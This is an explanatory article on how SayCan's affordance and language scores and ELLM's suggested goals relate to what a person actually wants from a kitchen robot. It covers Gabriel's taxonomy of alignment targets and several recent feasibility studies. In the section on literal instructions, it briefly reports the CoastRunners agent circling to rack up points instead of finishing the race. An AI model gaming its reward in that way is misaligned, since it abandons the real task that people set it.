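# What affordance scores and language-model-suggested goals say about what a person wants

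## Four questions an agent must answer before it acts

Some robots and software agents take instructions in ordinary language and use a language model to help choose their actions. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. Much of that text describes daily life, so the estimates reflect a lot of practical knowledge, for example, that a sponge can clean up a spill and that people open a drawer before putting something in it. It is less clear how much this knowledge reveals about what a particular person wants. Two methods, SayCan (2022) and ELLM (2023), help examine this question. They give an agent different kinds of knowledge, and neither includes a separate model of the person the agent works for.

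### A kitchen robot and some vocabulary

A person says "bring me a drink" to a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of such a robot with fifteen kitchen objects, eight of which were drinks: Coke, Pepsi, 7up, Red Bull, lime soda, grapefruit soda, tea and water.

The robot has a fixed list of skills. Each skill is a short behaviour that engineers have trained or programmed, with a text label such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". Fetching a drink takes several skills in sequence: find a can, pick it up, bring it to the person, and put it down.

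Each skill has a policy, the rule that picks the robot's next movement from its current state. The state is the situation at that moment, including where the arm is and what is on the counter. Engineers can write a policy by hand or have the robot learn one. A common way to learn a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Ahn and colleagues set the reward to 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it did not.

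A value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a given state onward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay, that estimate is a probability of success. If the robot grasps the can seven times in ten from its current position, its average reward and its chance of success are both 0.7.

Exploration means trying things out to learn which actions lead to reward. It is hard when reward is rare. A robot rewarded only when a drink reaches a person could wave its arm at random for a very long time and receive nothing. Researchers therefore often add an exploration reward, a bonus during training for trying things out, which is separate from the reward for the task itself.

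### SayCan and ELLM

Google and the robotics company Everyday Robots released SayCan in April 2022 and updated it that August with a stronger language model. They built it to address the problem that a language model can't see the room the robot is in. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) gives the example of GPT-3, an earlier language model, which answered "I spilled my drink, can you help?" by recommending a vacuum cleaner. The robot may have no vacuum cleaner, or may be unable to use one. SayCan therefore restricts the language model to scoring the skills on the robot's list. Each skill gets a language score, which is the probability the model gives to the skill's label as the next step for the instruction. It also gets an affordance score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates whether the robot can carry out the skill from its present state. SayCan multiplies the two scores,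 runs the skill with the highest product, adds that skill to the steps so far and repeats the process until "done" scores highest.

ELLM (Exploring with LLMs) applies at an earlier stage, when an agent is still learning and nobody has given it a task. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) presents it as an alternative to rewarding an agent for novelty. Television static and the possible arrangements of furniture in a house are endlessly novel, but an agent learns little of use from either. Du and colleagues instead give a language model a text description of the agent's situation and ask it to suggest goals. The agent earns an exploration reward when a description of what it has just done closely matches one of them. They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, and in Housekeep, a simulator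 in which an agent tidies a house. A robot learning this way in a kitchen might face a counter with a bottle on it, receive the suggested goal "pick up the bottle", and earn a reward for doing so.

*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 24 systems that combine reinforcement learning with language models, puts ELLM and SayCan on separate branches. ELLM uses a language model to set goals during training, so the model influences which abilities the agent learns. SayCan uses one to plan with skills the robot already has.

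### The four questions

Before the robot acts on "bring me a drink", it could ask four things about any action open to it:

- Can it be done? This is feasibility, and it depends on the robot and the room.
- Does it help with the words of the request? This depends on the sentence the person spoke.
- Is it useful to people in general? General usefulness is value for many of the goals people commonly have, averaged over those goals.
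- Does this person want it? This is a question about intent: what the person giving the instruction wants done on this occasion, whether or not the words say it.

The answers can easily differ. Suppose the person has a sore throat and wants the tea. The tea is behind three bags of chips, where the gripper usually fails. Water, a Red Bull and a sponge are within easy reach, but hardly anyone in this office likes Red Bull.

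| Action | Can it be done? | Does it help with the words? | Is it useful to people in general? | Does this person want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the sponge | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bring the Red Bull | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Bring the water | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bring the tea | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Water does well in every column except the last. A robot that checked only whether an action was feasible, fit the request and was generally useful would bring water. Most people would call that sensible, but the person with the sore throat wants tea. She may also be glad if the robot clears away the cold cup beside her, though she didn't ask for that.

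Changing one thing at a time shows more clearly that the four questions are separate. A longer gripper would bring the tea within reach without changing the other three columns. In an office full of Red Bull drinkers, the Red Bull would become generally useful, but this person would want it no more than before. A different request changes what counts as help. Ahn and colleagues' project page shows two requests that both start with a spilled Coke. When the person asks for "something to clean it up", SayCan plans to fetch a sponge, and when the person asks for "a replacement", it plans to fetch another can.

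If a colleague without a sore throat says the same four words to the same robot in the same kitchen, only the last column changes. Every score that SayCan computes stays the same, provided the robot's view of the room is also unchanged.

SayCan's affordance score estimates whether the robot can perform an action, and its language score estimates whether that action fits the request. ELLM is designed mostly to suggest generally useful goals. Du and colleagues want goals that are likely under "the distribution of goals humans care about", and they rank drinking water above walking into lava. They also want goals to be feasible in the agent's surroundings, such as chopping a tree only when one is in view. ELLM suggests these goals without an instruction and without reference to any particular person.

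The tests of SayCan also judge plans against the wording of the instruction. Ahn and colleagues ran 101 instructions, including a request for "something to quench my thirst", and asked three raters whether each plan could achieve the instruction. A plan passed if at least two agreed that it could. For "bring me a drink", the water and the Red Bull would presumably both pass, regardless of how the person's throat felt. This is a fair way to test a planner, but the pass rate does not measure the share of people who got what they were hoping for.

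### Intent and the things close to it

Intent is easy to confuse with other things an agent might follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. An agent could choose a different drink depending on which of these it follows.

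An instruction taken literally is the crudest guide. A robot asked for a drink could deliver someone's half-finished Pepsi from this morning and still have done what the words required. Gabriel's example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish. Gabriel also describes how an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An agent that understood the intention would avoid such results and respect unstated conditions, such as not knocking a laptop off the table on the way over. Gabriel thinks this is a lot to ask, because understanding what people imply may take a full model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning.

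Intent here is close to what Gabriel calls expressed intentions, with emphasis on the occasion and on what the words leave out. Intent can be incomplete. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom intentions belong to larger plans that are usually partial, with details filled in later. Someone who says "bring me a drink" may not have decided which one. Their intent then allows several drinks, and the robot makes no mistake by choosing among them. The person hoping for tea has decided but uses the same sentence, so the robot can't tell the two cases apart from the words alone.

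A person's lasting preferences can also differ from what she wants now. Suppose this person has taken a Coke on each of the last twenty afternoons. Her revealed preference, the one her behaviour shows, is for Coke, but today she wants tea. Her record is evidence about today, and often good evidence, but Gabriel describes two limits on what anyone can infer from it. The first is that many different sets of underlying wants would make the same behaviour the best choice, a problem researchers call degeneracy. She might have taken the Cokes because she likes the taste, because she needs the caffeine, or because they were the nearest cans, and each reason would lead her to want something different if the Coke ran out. The second is that behaviour is evidence only about choices people have actually faced. If the kitchen never had tea before today, her record can't show whether she would have chosen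 it.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align an AI system with a person's values, because preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adapted to poor circumstances. When a person is misinformed, her actual preferences can differ from her informed ones, which Gabriel defines as what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. For example, she may reach for the lime soda because she believes it has no sugar, but she might have wanted water if she had read the label.

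Her interests are what is objectively good for her, which on most days is perhaps water too. A robot that brings water to someone who wanted a Coke may be looking after her health, but it has not done what she wanted, and an improvement in her health would not be evidence that it had understood her correctly. Values, the last of Gabriel's targets, concern what the agent morally ought to do. If the only tea in the kitchen has a colleague's name on it, she has no right to it, even if she wants it and it might soothe her throat.

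Gabriel does not think an AI system should simply carry out a person's intentions, because people sometimes intend foolish or harmful things. He argues for principles that leave room for a person's direction within limits. So an agent that knows what a person wants may still have to decide whether to do it. Even a robot with good reason to refuse a request or offer something else must first understand the request, or it may be refusing something the person never wanted.

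### Where the word "affordance" comes from

The word "affordance" in "affordance score" comes from psychology, where it originally had a considerably wider meaning. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun in the 1960s. His best-known account of it is *The Theory of Affordances*, chapter 8 of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. The bibliography in Monoskop's *James J. Gibson* lists an earlier printing in a collection from 1977, the year Ahn and colleagues cite.

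Gibson defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, for good or ill. His examples include terrain, shelter, water, fire, tools and other animals, and he connects what they afford with the "values" and "meanings" of things. An affordance in this sense is a relation between a creature and its surroundings. For example, a crawling infant can't climb a step a metre high, but an adult can sit on it.

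Ahn and colleagues keep the relational part of Gibson's idea and drop most of the rest. Their score depends on the particular robot and its present state, as Gibson's idea would require, but it estimates only the chance that each skill on the robot's list will succeed. A can of cola affords grasping to the robot and drinking to the person, and the score covers only the grasping. It also leaves out whether what an object offers is good or ill. Fresh milk and spoiled milk offer very different things to whoever drinks them, but if the cartons are equally easy to pick up, their affordance scores should be the same.

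## Affordance scores and what they measure

SayCan runs the skill with the highest product of affordance score and language score. Ahn and colleagues derive this product from a short probability argument. The argument shows what each score has to represent, but it depends on assumptions that don't always hold in a kitchen.

### From two scores to one choice

The robot needs to know how likely it is that running a particular skill now will make progress on the instruction. The skill will either succeed or fail, so this probability has two parts:

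p(progress) = p(success) × p(progress after success) + p(failure) × p(progress after failure)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second part. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with a probability equal to its language score. In other words, the language score stands in for the chance that this was the right skill to run. That leaves the rule:

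p(progress | instruction, state, skill) ∝ p(skill succeeds | state, skill) × p(skill label | instruction)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". Proportionality is enough because the robot only has to rank its skills. The language scores don't add up to 1 because a language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation of a text, and most continuations are not on the robot's list. Rescaling all the scores by the same factor would not change the ranking.

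Suppose someone asks a robot for an apple and there is none in view. In this example, with made-up numbers, the language model gives "pick up the apple" a score of 0.6 and "find an apple" a score of 0.2. The chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.18, so the robot looks for an apple. It then adds "find an apple" to the steps so far and repeats the calculation. With the apple now in front of the camera, the chance of picking it up is much higher, so the robot chooses that skill.

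Both assumptions simplify a good deal. A grasp that knocks a can onto the floor leaves the person worse off than one that misses the can, but the rule counts both as zero progress. The rule also values a success based on words alone. Picking up a can counts as progress on "bring me a drink" even if the can is empty, because the affordance score covers only the grasp and the language model has no information about what is in the can.

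### Why a value function can serve as a probability

The rule needs a probability of success, which SayCan's value functions can supply. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so if the probability of success is p, the average reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

The robot needs this number before it starts the skill. Ahn and colleagues estimate it with temporal-difference learning, which trains the estimate at each moment towards the reward just received plus the estimate one moment later. Reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, but over many attempts the estimates for earlier moments come to reflect it. When the gripper has closed firmly around a can, the estimate should be close to 1. When the arm is still half a metre away, it should settle near the share of attempts from that position that succeed. Discounting the reward for delay would push the estimate below the chance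 of success. If every moment of delay took 1% off the reward, for example, a slow skill that always worked would have a value below 1.

In practice, the scores matched probabilities only loosely. The network's last step squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1, but that doesn't make the output an accurate probability. Ahn and colleagues write that they had to calibrate the values before using them as probabilities, and that they set the calibration by experiment.

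The policy that moves the arm also differs from the one used to compute the score. For picking up objects, the robot follows a policy that imitates human demonstrations, because such policies succeeded more often. The value function comes from a policy that learned the same skills by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The affordance score for "pick up the sponge" therefore estimates how well the policy trained in simulation would do, and it could mislead where the two policies tend to fail in different situations.

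### The scores SayCan used

Only one of the four formulas that Ahn and colleagues give for the main tests uses a learned value function.

| Skill | Affordance score | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | clamp((v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), 0, 1) | v, the learned value for this skill in the present state |
| Go to a place | clamp((100 − d) / (100 − 0), 0, 1) | d, the distance in metres |
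| Put down an object | 1.0 | Nothing |
| Stop ("done") | 0.1 | Nothing |

"Clamp" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. If the value function returns 0.32 for picking up the tea, the affordance score is 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4. If it returns 0.47, the score is 0.27 / 0.3 = 0.9. Any value of 0.5 or higher gives a score of 1. Ahn and colleagues chose 0.2 and 0.5 because the learned values generally ranged from about 0.2 for impossible grasps to about 0.5 for successful ones. The result is a useful scale from "no" to "yes", but a score of 0.9 is not a measured success rate of 90%.

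The formula for "go to" in the table corrects what looks like a misprint. In the published version, the numerator and denominator are both the maximum distance minus the minimum distance, so the score would be 1 at any distance. Ahn and colleagues describe the score as based on the distance d, so the numerator should presumably be the maximum minus d. On that reading, a table 5 metres away scores 0.95 and a counter 10 metres away scores 0.90. The score falls so slowly with distance that it makes little difference within one kitchen. It measures how near a place is, which is only a rough guide to whether the robot will get there.

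The affordance score for putting an object down is always 1.0. Ahn and colleagues justify this by saying that the language model's score already reflects that a robot must pick something up before putting it down. So for this skill, the language score is also the only measure of feasibility.

"Done" gets a constant affordance score of 0.1 so that the process ends when no skill is feasible. The low score also makes the robot less likely to stop, since "done" can beat a skill with an affordance score of 1 only if its language score is more than ten times as high. When a person asked for two sodas, the affordance scores kept the robot from ending the plan early after it had delivered a Coke, and it moved on to the Pepsi.

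None of these formulas includes the person's instruction. The value function's only language input is the skill's own label, so "pick up the coke can" gets the same affordance score whether the person said "bring me a drink" or "throw away the drinks". If two skills have nearly equal language scores, their affordance scores, which don't depend on the request, determine which one is chosen.

Other versions of SayCan used even simpler scores. For a set of drawer tasks, SayCan treated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot was next to the drawer. The plans for all 21 requests were correct, but the robot carried out only 33% of them, mostly because it failed to open the drawer far enough or close it fully. The open-source version, in which a robot arm moves coloured blocks on a table, had no value function, so it used an object detector instead. Calling both numbers "affordance scores"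 obscures the fact that they may have little to do with how often the robot has succeeded.

### What the scores added in tests

To find out what the affordance scores contribute, Ahn and colleagues planned the same 101 instructions without them in two ways. One used only the language scores. The other let the language model write each step freely, then matched the step to the skill label closest in meaning. The percentages show the share of plans the raters accepted.

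| Type of instruction | Number | With affordance scores | Language scores alone | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill | 15 | 100% | 73% | 87% |
| Abstract nouns ("a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 53% | 53% |
| Varied verbs ("restock") | 15 | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Dependent on the robot's state | 11 | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| Requests from the public and kitchen users | 15 | 87% | 67% | 80% |
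| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |

The affordance scores raised the number of correct plans from 68 to 85. Five of those 17 extra plans came from the eleven instructions that depend on the robot's state, where the number rose from two to seven. Several of these instructions ask the robot to put a Coke can on the far counter, but the robot starts in different situations, such as standing at the table or already holding the can at the counter. The right first step differs each time even though the words are the same, so information about the robot's current state should help most with these instructions. The scores did not increase the number of correct plans for instructions that already spelled out the steps.

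The rise from 53% to 67% for abstract nouns is a difference of two instructions out of fifteen, which is too few to show that affordance scores help a robot work out what someone means by "a fruit" or "a snack". The scores could also have helped by ruling out objects that weren't there. That would make a plan more workable without helping the robot identify which fruit the person had in mind.

Ahn and colleagues attribute 35% of the planning errors to affordance scores and 65% to the language model. In the group that depends on the robot's state, most of the remaining failures came from affordance functions that gave inaccurate scores for the situation.

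The robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. In the practice kitchen where it had learned its skills, it completed 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen it completed 60%, although the share of correct plans fell only from 84% to 81%. Ahn and colleagues say that SayCan can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high score.

### Where people's judgement enters

The affordance scores leave out the person giving the instruction, but they do depend on other people's judgments of what counts as success. Ahn and colleagues showed raters a video of each attempt along with the command for that skill, and an attempt earned the reward if two out of three raters agreed that it had worked. The raters judged whether the robot had picked up the sponge, without considering whether anybody wanted it.

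Raters also marked attempts as unsafe if the robot hit something, undesirable if it disturbed objects unrelated to the skill, and infeasible if the skill was impossible or already complete. The engineers left all such attempts out of the data for the imitation policies. This builds into how the robot moves a standard of care that most people would presumably share, such as not sweeping the chips onto the floor while reaching for the tea.

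The list of skills also reflects the engineers' judgement. Ahn and colleagues proposed 551 skills covering 17 objects, based on what people might commonly ask a kitchen robot to do. They then used the ones that worked well and combined easily into longer tasks. They left out knocking objects over and moving one object close to another, since these are not naturally part of longer tasks, and they kept drawers out of the main tests because the robot was too unreliable with them. SayCan therefore has no score for knocking over a can, even if somebody wants that done. The engineers' choices give some information about what people in a kitchen are likely to ask for, but not about what a particular person is asking for now.

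### Adding a payoff score

*SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2024) changed SayCan's feasibility estimate and added a third score to the product. The system makes a whole plan before acting, and they tested it in simulated environments. Its "Can" model is a small language model that takes the goal, the steps so far and a proposed next action, and returns a number between 0 and 1. SayCan's feasibility estimate does not take the goal as input.

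Hazra and colleagues include the goal so that the model can detect when the task is finished, but their training method may give the goal a larger role. The positive examples are the actions that an expert planner took next, and the negative examples are actions from other moments in the same plan or from other plans. Some of the negative examples would have been possible at that moment, but training lowers their scores anyway. The score therefore probably reflects both what the agent can do and what an expert would do next to reach the goal.

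The third score, "Pay", is higher for actions that lead to the goal quickly. The last action of a successful plan gets a score of 1, and each earlier action gets the score of the one after it multiplied by a fixed discount. With a discount of 0.6, the last three actions get 0.36, 0.6 and 1. Actions taken from unrelated plans get 0. In one puzzle, an agent must fetch a purple box from behind a locked door, and a green ball blocks the door. The Can model gives about the same score to picking up the key first and picking up the ball first. The Pay model gives the ball a higher score, which leads to a plan of seven steps. The plan without Pay takes nine because the agent has to drop the key and pick it up again.

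In that puzzle environment, with the language model Vicuna and a planner that picks one action at a time, 62 of 100 plans reached the goal using language scores alone. Adding Can raised this to 81, and adding Pay as well raised it to 88. On unfamiliar problems, the added scores sometimes lowered success. In a task of putting blocks into bowls, with new colours and longer sequences, another language model, Flan-T5, succeeded in 94 of 100 cases by itself, in 26 with Can, and in 18 with both Can and Pay. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the learned Can and Pay models did not carry over to situations unlike their training data.

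"Payoff" here measures how directly an action leads to the stated goal, not what the person gets out of the result. A robot with a Pay score might take fewer steps and still bring the wrong drink.

### Feasibility guessed by a vision-language model

Learning a value function from trials takes a lot of computation. Ahn and colleagues trained theirs for about 100 hours on 16 specialised chips, while 6,000 other processes ran simulated attempts and did supporting calculations. A method that needs less computation is to show a picture of the scene to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and ask it what the robot could do there.

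In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) tested how well vision-language models infer which objects a robot can act on when its body is unlike ours. They described six robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the latest public models of their kind in September 2025. Each robot was a cylinder half a metre tall with one ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. For comparison, they also included a humanoid robot with the abilities of a person. The models listed the objects each robot could act on in real and computer-generated scenes containing 100 kinds of objects.

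The study grades these lists with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect list and falls when the model includes something the robot can't do or misses something it can. Gemini did best for the six unusual robots, with an average of 0.5. For the humanoid, Claude scored 0.53, GPT-5 scored 0.51 and Gemini scored 0.36.

Most of the errors were omissions, in which the models overlooked an ability the robot had. The models seldom credited a robot with an ability it lacked, except in lifting and cutting. The lifting robot could only lift things it could get underneath, but Claude and GPT-5 listed objects lying on the ground. The cutting robot could only cut paper, plastic or wood, but the models also suggested a golf ball and a screwdriver.

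For the humanoid, the models tended to list ordinary human actions, such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed toy, instead of the pushing and lifting that the test counted as correct. This lowered their scores, although a robot with human abilities could surely throw a ball. Jones and colleagues suggest that the models fall back on what people usually do with objects because their training data consists largely of people doing things. The models also did better with food and sports equipment than with building materials. A badly calibrated value function makes a different kind of error. It can be wrong about the robot, but because it is learned from trials, there is no reason to expect its errors to lean towards what humans generally do.

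An important limit of the study is that it measures only how well the models agree with people's judgement of what the robots could do. The tools are imagined additions to a real robot base, and human annotators supplied the correct answers. If a robot had actually tried to push each object, both the models and the annotators might have turned out to be wrong.

Such guesses can also be too optimistic. *HELP* (2025) reports that a feasibility estimator in a household task planner was right 77% of the time. It correctly rejected "write Python code" but accepted assembling a jigsaw puzzle and folding laundry for a robot that could only pick things up.

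A guess is more flexible than a learned score in that it can take the request into account. Jones and colleagues briefly tried adding a simple task description, and the average score for the unusual robots rose by 0.03 to 0.1. But once the task affects the guess, the number no longer measures feasibility alone.

### How recent planners estimate feasibility

Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a single policy that turns camera images and a short command into movements. It accepts commands in open-ended language, so engineers have no fixed list of skills to score one by one. The planner that issues the commands must learn which ones the robot can carry out in some other way.

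Some planners use the prompt to ask the language model what the robot can do. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) includes a prompt that requires a command the robot can finish within ten seconds and tells the model to consider the policy's affordances in light of past steps and the current state. The model returns only a command, so nobody can inspect its estimate of feasibility separately, as they could with SayCan's two scores. The prompt in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) does ask for a probability of success, based on the available skills and the scene. Both estimates depend on how well the model understands a body it has never controlled. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more cautious. It holds that a language model lacks the physical understanding to choose the best way to grip a box, so its method has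 the model list several ways, such as from the side or from the top, for use in reinforcement learning.

Other planners learn from what the robot has done. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, let a robot arm attempt a task up to five times. After each attempt, a vision-language model compares pictures from before and after every step and records whether the step worked, what happened instead and why. The planner uses these notes to plan the next attempt. In one case it learned that a green sponge was too wide for the gripper, which it could hardly have inferred from general knowledge about sponges. A version that replanned each time without notes almost never completed a task.

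The notes can also mislead. Shah and colleagues found that the planner kept choosing a step that had worked once, even after several later failures, and that it sometimes attributed a clumsy movement to the wording of the command. Still, judging an attempt afterwards seems easier for these models than choosing the next action. *MotorMind* (2026) tested general vision-language models with 240 questions about robot tasks, and every model did worse at choosing the next action than at recognising progress or completion. Accuracy at choosing ranged from 18.75% to 60%.

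SayCan's affordance score also covers only the next step, and a step that is easy now can make a later one impossible. For example, a robot might put a can down where the drawer needs to open. To avoid this, Text2Motion, a planner described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether a whole sequence of skills fits together geometrically. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) presents a planner that searches ahead through possible subgoals and gives each one a probability of success. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that an action can look safe and likely to work but leave the robot with no way to finish. It adds that this kind of dead end is specific to a policy, so another controller might still succeed from the same position.

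A robot can also look around before it decides. The system in *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026) gathers visual evidence, then goes ahead, looks further, or halts if, for example, a required object is missing. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has a vision-language model compare the predicted outcomes of several movements with the instruction, and calibrates the model's confidence so that the robot can detect uncertainty.

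Some recent work uses "affordance" for more than physical possibility. In *ADAPT*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated household test in which a microwave may be in use, a pan may have been used already or a cloth may be dirty. The instructions don't mention these conditions. SayCan completed fewer than 1% of the tasks, even with perfect information about which objects were visible. Even the best method completed only about 21% in unfamiliar rooms. It included a small vision-language model trained on pictures of usable and unusable objects, and this model recognised the objects' condition more accurately than larger commercial models.

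An occupied microwave is a physical obstacle, but a dirty cloth fits into a drawer as easily as a clean one. Chen and colleagues treat the dirty cloth as unavailable because most people would think it improper to put away unwashed, and in their test the task is complete only if the cloth is clean. The label "unavailable" therefore reflects a common opinion, and someone who keeps dirty cloths in a drawer until laundry day would want the robot to ignore the label.

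## The language score as the only part that reads the request

SayCan's affordance scores don't depend on what the person asks for, so the request can affect the robot's choice only through the language score. That score also depends on the text the language model was trained on and on a set of examples that the engineers wrote.

### Scoring a fixed list of labels

A language model normally writes freely, one likely word at a time. Ahn and colleagues point out that a model asked how a robot would bring someone an apple might suggest buying one at a nearby store. SayCan prevents such answers by treating each label on the robot's list as a possible continuation and recording the probability the model assigns to it.

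That probability is a product with one factor for each word or piece of a word. The prompt is the text the model receives:

p(label | prompt) = p(first word | prompt) × p(second word | prompt, first word) × …

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the model gives "find" a probability of 0.6, "a" after "find" 0.5, and "sponge" after "find a" 0.4 (these numbers are made up). The label "find a sponge" scores 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. If "an" gets 0.1 after "find" and "apple" gets 0.3 after "find an", the label "find an apple" scores 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.018.

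The name of a skill affects its language score because the score is built from words. Ahn and colleagues report that labels need natural wording and that misspellings, or using "a" instead of "an", can cause problems. An awkward label for the tea would lower its score for everyone, including the person who wants tea.

The prompt is written as a conversation in which the person asks "How would you bring me a coke can?" and the robot's answer begins "I would: 1." Once SayCan has chosen "find a coke can", it adds those words to the answer, and the model scores every skill again for step 2. "Pick up the coke can" should now score much higher, since people usually pick up what they have just found. The added text records only that the robot chose a skill. If the can slips out of the gripper, the prompt still lists the pick-up as a step, and only the affordance scores can reflect the failure.

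### Where the request enters the calculation

The language score depends on the instruction and on the labels chosen so far. The person's intent can change the robot's choice only by changing the instruction, because intent is not a separate input. If the person with the sore throat says "bring me a drink", SayCan has no information about her throat. If she says "my throat hurts, bring me a drink", the score for finding the tea may well rise, because people often write about tea and sore throats together.

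A human helper might also notice her coughing or see the empty teacup in her hand. The robot's camera could capture both, but SayCan does not pass the image to the language model. It uses the image to estimate whether skills will succeed and to guide the arm. The model's prompt contains the engineers' examples, the current request and the steps chosen so far, but not earlier conversations, so anything she said about her tastes yesterday is missing unless she repeats it.

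### The person's words and common associations

Some of the test instructions contain information about the speaker. One is "Redbull is my favorite drink, can I have one please?" In another, the speaker says they like fruits and asks for something they would like. The apple was the only fruit in that kitchen, so the stated preference was enough to determine the choice.

The language score can also handle some variation in how people phrase a request. Ahn and colleagues tried three requests in English, Chinese, French and Spanish, and SayCan planned eleven of the twelve versions correctly, failing only on a French request for help cleaning up a spilled Coke.

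Requests often leave out details, which common associations then fill in. When someone said they had just worked out and asked for a drink and a snack to recover, the robot brought water and an apple. Ahn and colleagues explain that the request calls for something healthy, so soda and chips would be a worse choice. That is a sensible guess about people who have been exercising, but this person might have wanted the energy bar or something salty. The association comes from what many people have written, and it applies to everyone who uses the same sentence.

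Words and their associations are hard to separate in practice. This person said "workout," which narrows down what they are likely to want, but the step from "workout" to "apple" relies on other people's habits.

### What the engineers' examples add

The main prompt also contains 17 examples, by Ahn and colleagues' count, of requests with suitable plans. They tested how much these examples matter by running 50 instructions in a text-only simulator. The simulator supplied affordance scores that fitted a known solution, along with some distracting alternatives, and checked whether SayCan recovered the solution.

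| Number of examples in the prompt | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans that also ended with "done" | 10% | 64% | 68% | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| Correct plans, whether or not they ended | 52% | 74% | 76% | 84% | 80% | 88% |

More than half of the rise from 10% to 88% came from plans stopping at the right point. Even without examples, the model handled "Can I have a redbull please?", which suggests it could draw on ordinary text to interpret a simple request. The examples seem mainly to have made the format of a plan clear. Differences of one or two instructions, such as the dip at eight examples, mean little in a set of 50.

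The examples also contain choices about what people mean. In one, a person asks for "some snacks" and the robot brings a Twix and dried fruit. Someone had to decide that "some snacks" meant two items, one of them a chocolate bar. In another, a person has finished a drink and asks the robot to throw it away and bring a Mountain Dew. The robot's plan starts with finding a Sprite can, although the person never mentioned Sprite. In all the examples, the robot completes an underspecified request with a definite choice and never asks which snack or drink the person means.

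Neither the Twix nor the dried fruit was among the fifteen objects in the test kitchen, which probably limited their influence on particular choices. Ahn and colleagues warn that examples containing too many of the objects used in planning bias the results towards those objects, so that if every example is about apples, the scores for apples will be off. They give no figures for the size of this effect, but an engineer's choice of examples can make the robot more or less likely to choose an apple whenever someone asks for a snack.

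### Errors and better language models

The language model accounted for 65% of SayCan's planning errors, and the affordance scores accounted for the rest. Only 16 of the 101 plans failed in the practice kitchen, so if the percentages refer to those failures, the language model accounted for about ten and the affordance scores for about six.

Some of SayCan's language errors had little to do with working out what a person wanted. Most failures on long tasks happened because the language model ended the plan too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects. SayCan had a different problem with negation, in requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", perhaps because mentioning an apple makes the word "apple" more likely to follow, even when the person has ruled it out. Loose descriptions, such as a request for a drink with caffeine, were also difficult because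 the model had to connect the description with several products not labeled as containing caffeine.

A better language model reduced the number of errors. With FLAN, an earlier model trained to follow instructions, SayCan planned 70% of the instructions correctly. With PaLM, which had about four times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), it planned 84% correctly. That is 14 more correct plans, but they were unevenly spread:

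- Single-skill commands gained five plans and long tasks gained four.
- Requests with varied verbs gained three, and those from the public and kitchen users gained two.
- Abstract nouns, such as "a snack" or "a soda", gained only one, from nine correct plans to ten out of fifteen.
- Instructions that depended on the robot's state did not improve, and those with the steps spelled out lost one.

Abstract nouns improved least with PaLM among the groups of requests that improved. These are the requests in which the robot most often has to choose an object for the person. Ahn and colleagues attribute the weak results for nouns to the number of options, since the robot had fifteen objects and five locations to choose from but only six verbs.

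Both models are old now, and a current one would probably handle negation and caffeine better. That would let the robot make fuller use of what the person said, but it would not supply a preference the person left out.

### Writing a reason before scoring

Ahn and colleagues also tried having the model reason in words first. The idea came from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which added worked reasoning to the examples in a prompt so that the model would write out its own reasoning before answering. On arithmetic problems, the method gave little benefit when the reasoning came after the answer. Wei and colleagues also report that chain-of-thought prompting improved PaLM's results on SayCan's set of instructions and plans.

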